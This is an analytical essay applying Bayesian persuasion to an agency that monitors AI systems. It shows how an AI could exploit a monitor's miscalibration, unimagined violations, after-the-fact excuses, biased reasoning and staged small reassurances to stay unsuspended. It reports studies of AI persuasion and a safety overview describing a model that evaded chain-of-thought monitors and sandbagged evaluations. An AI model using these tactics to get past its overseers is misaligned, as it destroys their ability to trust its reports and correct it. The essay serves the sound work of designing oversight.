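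| Scoring AIs against each other | Two violators that both claim compliance confirm each other | Matching mistakes score as well as matching truths |
| Coupled rewards | Both AIs overshoot by the shared bias, and the gap between them is zero | Both miss the right action by the same amount |
| A weak monitor | A monitor with the stronger system's bias leaves it uncorrected, except under the menu | The monitor can't see the right action, so it can't correct the stronger system's mistake |

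Shared errors are the hardest of these problems to notice because the AIs may be reporting everything they know. Suppose a rival and the AI under review disclose all they can find, but their training has left both unable to detect the same 30 percent of violations. If the agency treats an "all clear" as certain, it continues with 12 violators in every 100 arrangements and loses 0.48 points per arrangement on average. The rival would gain from exposing those violations but doesn't know about them.

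## When humans misjudge how the evidence was produced

A blind spot that two AIs share misleads the agency because the agency overestimates the accuracy of their reports. It can make the same mistake with a single monitor. Suppose the agency believes that the monitor clears one violator in six, but it actually clears one in two. In 100 arrangements, 60 compliant AIs and 20 violators get an "all clear". After each of these reports, the agency believes the AI complied with probability 0.9, but only 75 percent of the cleared AIs did. The agency gains 60 points from the compliant AIs and loses 180 on the violators, so its average payoff is −1.2. Without any evidence, it would have suspended every AI and got zero.

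The agency's belief averages 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, although its prior was 0.6. The agency sees no error because it expects an "all clear" only two-thirds of the time, which would give an average of 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6. The guarantees that beliefs are right on average and that evidence can't hurt hold only if the agency correctly understands the evidence design.

### A monitor that is looser than the agency thinks

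An agency that oversaw many arrangements might notice that it was getting 80 all clears per hundred instead of the 67 it expected. This could mean either that the monitor is looser than the agency thought or that more AIs comply. If the agency assumes the monitor is as strict as it thought, it will conclude that 76 percent of AIs comply, and its belief after an "all clear" will rise from 0.9 to 0.95. To find the real explanation, it would need some cases where it knew the truth from another source, such as violations it had staged.

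The AI's best design makes the agency especially vulnerable to this mistake because it leaves the agency's belief exactly at the threshold. If the monitor is even slightly looser than the agency believes, the agency loses 0.036 points per arrangement for each extra percentage point of violators cleared. A stricter standard of proof provides some room for error. If the agency requires a belief of 0.95 to continue, the monitor can clear about twice as many violators as the agency thinks before the agency loses anything. At 0.99, it can clear 11 times as many.

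An agency loses less by trusting a monitor too little than by trusting it too much. If it wrongly believed that a perfect monitor missed half of all violators, it would suspend everyone and lose 0.6 points per arrangement. If it wrongly believed a monitor that clears everyone was strict, it would lose 3 points.

An agency that admits its doubt about the design avoids the harm that comes from being confident and wrong. Suppose it thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the monitor clears one violator in six and a 5 percent chance that it clears half. The agency can treat this as a single monitor that clears 18.3 percent of violators. The posterior after an "all clear" is then 0.89, so the agency suspends. If its probabilities for the two designs are accurate, the original guarantee still holds.

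### When the two sides start from different beliefs

The AI and the agency might agree on how the monitor works but disagree about the prior probability that the AI complies. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies this kind of open disagreement, in which each side knows that the other has a different prior but does not change its own in response.

Their main result is easy to see in odds. Suppose the agency's prior that the AI will comply is 0.6, or odds of 3 to 2, and the AI puts its own chance of complying at 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3. The agency's odds are 2.25 times the AI's. If the monitor clears every compliant AI and one violator in six, an "all clear" multiplies both odds by 6. The agency's odds rise to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9, and the AI's rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. The agency's odds are still 2.25 times the AI's, and any other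 inconclusive report would leave the same ratio.

Alonso and Câmara prove that each side's posterior determines the other's in this way, whatever evidence design produced it. Disagreement therefore gives the sender no new ways to move the receiver. The concave closure still works once the sender's payoff is written as a function of one side's beliefs. In the running example, the AI's best design doesn't change, because the limit of one violator in six depends only on the agency's prior.

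Each side still expects its own beliefs to average to its own prior, but the AI, as sender, no longer expects the agency's beliefs to average to the agency's prior. An AI that gives itself a 40 percent chance of complying expects the agency's belief to fall from 0.6 to 0.45 on average. One that gives itself a 90 percent chance expects it to rise to 0.825.

This can make evidence attractive to a sender who would otherwise stay silent. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a new project. The project's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects.

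| Benefit of the project | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The bureaucrat's effort matches the benefit he expects, which is 1.7. The politician expects a benefit of only 1.1, but she can still gain by running a trial that shows only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. If it is, his effort drops to 1.5. If it isn't, he rules out the middle value and his effort rises to 1.83. He thinks the second result has a 60 percent chance, but she thinks it has a 90 percent chance, so she expects his effort to average 1.8. She gains because they disagree about how the trial will turn out, so she doesn't have to deceive him about it.

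An AI's offer of evidence might therefore reveal how likely it thinks it is to comply. Suppose the agency sets the AI's autonomy equal to its belief in compliance, and the AI's payoff equals its autonomy. If both start with a prior of 0.6, the AI gets 0.6 on average under any design. If the agency's prior is 0.6 but the AI thinks it has an 80 percent chance of complying, the AI prefers full disclosure, from which it expects 0.8. If the AI thinks the chance is 40 percent, it prefers to reveal nothing and keep 0.6.

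Alonso and Câmara point out that the same behaviour can arise when the sender has private information and the receiver doesn't realise it. A sender who knows the receiver is unaware will choose evidence as if the two openly disagreed. An AI that already expected to break the terms would then stay silent, and an agency that didn't treat the silence as evidence would miss the clue.

### Violations that nobody thought of

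Alonso and Câmara assume that the sender and the receiver both give every state a positive probability. An agency that has never imagined a certain kind of violation gives it a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise that probability because it works by multiplying the prior.

Suppose that in 100 arrangements, 54 AIs comply, 36 violate the terms in ways the agency has considered, and 10 violate them in a way it hasn't. The agency considers only the first two groups, so its prior probability of compliance is again 0.6. Even if its monitor catches every violation it was built to detect, the 10 unimagined ones get an "all clear". The agency is certain that each cleared AI complied, but only 84 percent did, and it loses 0.36 points per arrangement. Further reports can't correct the error, because the agency is already certain.

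The agency can protect itself by reserving some probability for violations it hasn't thought of and assuming that its monitor misses all of them. The guarantee then holds if the reserve is about right. But even a small reserve can make persuasion impossible. If the reserve is above 6.25 percent and the agency divides the rest 60 to 40 as before, even ruling out every known violation leaves its belief below 0.9, so it suspends every AI, including the honest ones. Honest and dishonest AIs would both want to persuade the agency to drop its reserve, and no record of past violations could show how large the reserve should be.

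### Explanations that arrive after the report

Sometimes an agency decides how it thinks a monitor works only after the report has arrived. If the monitor raises an alarm, the AI may have an explanation, which might even be true.

Joshua Schwartzstein and Adi Sunderam study this kind of persuasion in *Using Models to Persuade* (2021). Their receiver adopts a proposed explanation if it makes what she has seen more likely than her own explanation does. The running example shows how permissive this rule is, even though it sounds reasonable and scientists also compare theories by how well they fit the data.

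Suppose the agency believes, correctly, that compliant AIs trigger an alarm 10 percent of the time and violators 80 percent of the time. It then expects alarms in 38 percent of arrangements, and an alarm should lower its belief in compliance from 0.6 to 0.16. After an alarm, the AI claims that a recent update made the monitor react to the detailed records that compliant AIs keep, so that a compliant AI always triggers an alarm and a violator does so one time in six. If this were true, alarms would occur 67 percent of the time, so the claim explains the alarm better than the agency's original belief does. The agency accepts the claim, and its belief in compliance rises to 0.9.

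The 67 percent limit comes from Bayes plausibility. Under any single account, a report that raises the agency's belief from 0.6 to 0.9 can occur at most two-thirds of the time. The AI can therefore explain away any report that the agency's own account makes less than 67 percent likely. The agency expects an "all clear" from this monitor 62 percent of the time, so the AI can also offer an account of it that raises the agency's belief from 0.87 to 0.9. The agency would then continue after every report. Its belief would always be 0.9, and it would lose 3 points per arrangement, the same as with no monitor.

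Even a perfect monitor doesn't solve this, because the agency would expect alarms only 40 percent of the time, which leaves room for an excuse that fits better. An agency with a prior of 0.3 is harder to mislead. It expects alarms from a perfect monitor 70 percent of the time, while an excuse that raised its belief to 0.9 could make them at most 33 percent likely. Agencies are therefore easier to talk out of an alarm when they didn't expect one.

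More detail can also make the problem worse. In the example of the ten daily logs, each log is clean 95 percent of the time for a compliant AI and half the time for a violator. A record in which only the fourth day looks bad has a probability of about 2 percent on the agency's account, because there are so many other possible records. A story that explains exactly why the fourth day looked bad will easily give that record a higher probability.

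The agency can restore part of the original result by committing to one account of how the report was produced before seeing it. The same account must then cover both the "all clear" and the alarm, so the agency's beliefs under that account average to 0.6 and it can't continue after both reports. The account may still be false, as in the opening example.

Language models can already give persuasive accounts of their own reliability. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, the persuading model tells the receiver how often it would lie. One sample message asks a car buyer to assume that if the car is bad, the seller will lie 80 percent of the time and otherwise admit it. By admitting to some lying, the seller gives the buyer a number to use in Bayes' rule. An AI in the running example could similarly say that it would admit a violation five times in six. If the agency believed this, a claim of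 compliance would raise its belief to 0.9, even if the AI would never admit a violation.

The experiment used eight persuading models and five receiving models on 100 test cases. When the persuaders knew the receiver's payoffs, they succeeded 82 percent of the time with an account that included explicit calculations, 77 percent with one in ordinary language, and about 60 percent with ordinary appeals. The gap was smaller when the persuaders had to work out the payoffs themselves. They then succeeded 82 and 92 percent of the time with these two kinds of account, and about 80 percent without one.

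The persuader was free to lie more often than it said it would. The results therefore show that a sender's unenforced claim about how it produces its messages can be persuasive, at least to language models, some of which were told to reason by Bayes' rule. A fully rational receiver would notice that a sender who always lied could make the same claim.

### Errors that follow a rule

An agency can also know the design, hold a reasonable prior and still reason incorrectly. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) reviews a model of such receivers that de Clippel and Zhang published in 2022. In their model, the receiver's belief after a report is a fixed distortion of the correct posterior, so two reports that should lead to the same belief always do, even if that belief is wrong.

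In one common example, the receiver gives evidence too much or too little weight:

odds after the report = odds before the report × (ratio in Bayes' rule)^β

A receiver with β = 1 reacts correctly to evidence, one with β = 2 overreacts, and one with β = 0.5 underreacts. The rule gives the following results in the running example, assuming that the AI knows β and designs its evidence accordingly.

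| β | Violators cleared | Correct posterior after "all clear" | AI's payoff | Agency's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8% | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 40.8% | 0.79 | 0.76 | −0.87 |

In all three cases the agency's belief after an "all clear" is 0.9, so it can't tell from its own beliefs which kind of reasoner it is. Overreacting harms the agency, while underreacting protects it, as it protected the receiver who mixed the correct posterior with her prior.

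*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) restates de Clippel and Zhang's theorem that the sender's best payoff is still the height of a concave closure at the prior, once the payoff curve is redrawn to allow for the distortion. With β at 2, the agency continues when the correct posterior is at least 0.79, so the jump in the AI's payoff curve moves from 0.9 to 0.79, and the AI's payoff is 0.6/0.79, or 0.76. The correct posteriors still average to the prior, but the agency's own beliefs don't, so evidence can harm it.

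The same error can help or hurt the agency, depending on the prior. Suppose the agency ignores its prior and judges only by the report, as if compliance and violation had been equally likely. If the true prior probability of compliance is 0.6, the agency is too demanding and earns 0.2 under the AI's best design. If it is 0.3, the agency is too trusting and loses 0.4.

An AI can also gain by spreading evidence over time when the receiver is biased. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that releasing evidence in steps never helps the sender against a receiver who reasons correctly, but can help against one whose beliefs are distorted. The agency described earlier gives the correct posterior a weight of only 0.8, so a single "all clear" has to justify a belief of 0.975 to persuade it. Such a report can clear only 3.8 percent of violators.

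Now suppose the AI issues two reports, and the agency starts each time from the belief it currently holds. The first report should raise the agency's belief to 0.85 but raises it only to 0.8. The second should raise it from 0.8 to 0.925 but raises it only to 0.9. Together, they clear 8.6 percent of violators, and the agency's payoff falls from 0.46 to 0.29. The AI needs less evidence in total because the agency discounts two modest steps less than one large one. An AI that issues a steady series of small reassurances could therefore be doing so deliberately.

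The limit on how often the sender can get his way may also disappear if the receiver applies Bayes' rule but doesn't maximise an expected payoff, like the traveller who dislikes uncertainty. Her beliefs still average to the prior. *Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* gives an example that can be adapted to the agency. Suppose an AI is equally likely to have any of four aims, three tolerable and one dangerous, and the agency continues if it is at least two thirds sure that the AI has a particular tolerable aim. Under full disclosure it continues 75 percent of the time. But the AI can use three reports, each naming a different tolerable aim. If its aim is tolerable, it issues the report naming that aim, and if its aim is dangerous, it issues one of the three at random. After any report, the agency is 75 percent sure of the aim named, so it always continues.

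The same method works on an agency that maximises its expected payoff if the agency must choose among three sets of safeguards, each suited to one aim. The agency continues every time because it always thinks it knows which safeguards to use.

People's errors are probably less regular than any of these models allow. In the laboratory study by Fréchette and colleagues, receivers' guesses depended on whether a message carried the word "red" or "blue", even when both messages supported the same conclusion. A model that only distorts the correct posterior can't fully describe someone who also reacts to wording. The AI might gain from choosing its words as well as its evidence, and the theorem doesn't limit that gain.

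### Language models as persuaders

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* tests language models as senders, with other language models as receivers. The sender argues for a claim taken from collections of human debates, such as posts on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. The receiver rates its position before and after the exchange on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The tests covered 475 cases, with either one message or three rounds of conversation.

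With one message, the best sender, DeepSeek-R1, moved the receiver by 0.23 points on average. Over three rounds, it moved the receiver by 1.27 points, compared with 1.04 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.62 for GPT-4o. All three models are now old. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, raised the average three-round gain of a much smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, from 0.21 to 0.38 against the receiver used in training. The smaller model also improved against two receivers not used in training.

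The choice of receiver mattered as much as the choice of sender. Before any training, the small model moved one receiver, Mistral-7B, by 1.34 points over three rounds, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1 moved the most resistant receiver. An agency that uses a language model to read an AI's reports should therefore choose that model carefully.

These gains are weak evidence of Bayesian persuasion in the strict sense. If a rational receiver's stance rose in proportion to its belief, and its prior were accurate, its average stance wouldn't change however skilful the sender was. Some of the gains could still be of the kind the theory describes, because on a seven-step scale a small change in belief can move a receiver from one step to the next. But an average shift of more than a point suggests that the receivers were also yielding to argument.

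Forty-five people reviewed 149 conversations to check the simulated receivers, and judged the changes in stance reasonable in direction and size. Their judgement doesn't show whether the receivers ended up closer to the truth, and many of the claims were matters of opinion with no agreed answer to compare against.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about human receivers. It reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject.

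The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions and the rest at least semifinalists at a leading international contest. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, which reduced the AI systems' lead but didn't eliminate it.

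The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write at roughly their length and speed. The debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds, while the AI's normal replies averaged 294 words and arrived within a second. Under the limits, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

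The most important finding for an agency is that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The impression that an AI is sincere was about equally likely whether or not its claims were true, so by Bayes' rule it should barely change anyone's belief. People who rely on that impression are overrating how well their own judgement detects false claims.

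In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. People could give away any part of a £1 bonus, and those who talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who talked to a canvasser. In a follow-up months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. This fading matters less if the agency needs to be persuaded only once, on the day it decides.

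The experiments don't test whether an AI could persuade trained inspectors that it had kept an agreement. The participants were paid volunteers discussing policy, where a change of mind isn't necessarily a mistake. They had little at stake, no logs to consult and no colleague whose job was to disagree. They also didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI. An inspector would know, and might be more guarded, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

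### What monitors can read in an AI's reasoning

Developers now rely partly on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The agency needs to know how often such a monitor misses a violation, and that rate can change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT‑6 Astra reports that the model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

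OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. They show what Astra can do when instructed, but are little evidence of how often it would try this unprompted. The company found no sign that the model hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and found Astra less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.

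Astra's flag count, half of Sol's, is hard to interpret for the same reason as the 80 all clears. It depends both on how often the model misbehaves and on how often the monitor catches it. If the monitor caught the same share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, Astra misbehaved half as often. If it caught half the share, Astra misbehaved just as often. The true rate could fall between these or outside them. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors when told to makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that the monitor caught a smaller share of its misbehaviour, but doesn't show that this happened.

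An agency that measured a monitor's miss rate on one model and applied that figure to the model's successor could make the same mistake as in the opening example. It would believe the chance was one in six when it was actually one in two. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought.

### Would a superintelligence always know the agency better?

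A sender can exploit any of these errors that it understands. A superintelligence might know how much weight the agency gives to evidence, which violations the agency has never imagined and which excuses it would accept. It might predict these better than the agency could, since people are poor judges of their own biases. On this view, no amount of care in interpreting evidence would help the agency, because the AI would already have planned for it.

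Knowing the receiver gives a sender less power if the receiver makes no mistakes. The AI in the basic model knows the agency's prior, payoffs and reasoning perfectly, but it still can't get the agency to continue more than two times in three, or leave the agency worse off than it would be with no evidence. The danger comes from the agency's errors, because an AI that knows about them can choose the evidence that makes them most harmful.

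Simple tests leave less room for error. Suppose an agreement limits how much computing power an AI may use, and inspectors physically count the chips in a sealed building. If the agency continues whenever the count is within the limit and suspends otherwise, its payoff is 0.6 − 3.6v, where v is the share of violators that pass. This payoff doesn't depend on the agency's psychology, so an AI would gain nothing from understanding that psychology perfectly.

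But people choose the tests and decide what to do with the results. The number v describes how the test performs against this AI, which may know ways to pass that nobody has imagined, such as using chips in a building that isn't on the inspectors' list. The simple rule protects the agency only if the agency follows it, and the AI can still argue that this alarm is an exception.

The running example shows how reliably the agency would need to resist the AI's arguments. Suppose a perfect test exposes every violator, but the AI sometimes talks the agency into continuing. If it succeeds with one violator in ten, the agency's payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.24. At one in six, the payoff falls to zero, and beyond that the agency would do better to have no test and suspend everyone.

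In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48 percent of the people who began by opposing a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. Policy opinions are probably much easier to change than a written rule about alarms, so the 48 percent figure can't be used to estimate how often inspectors would give way. But the models in those experiments were far from superintelligent, and one in six is a hard limit to meet for anyone who has to listen to the AI's explanation. The case for simple tests is therefore strongest when the people who act on the result never hear the AI explain it. But then they would also not hear the true explanation of a false alarm.
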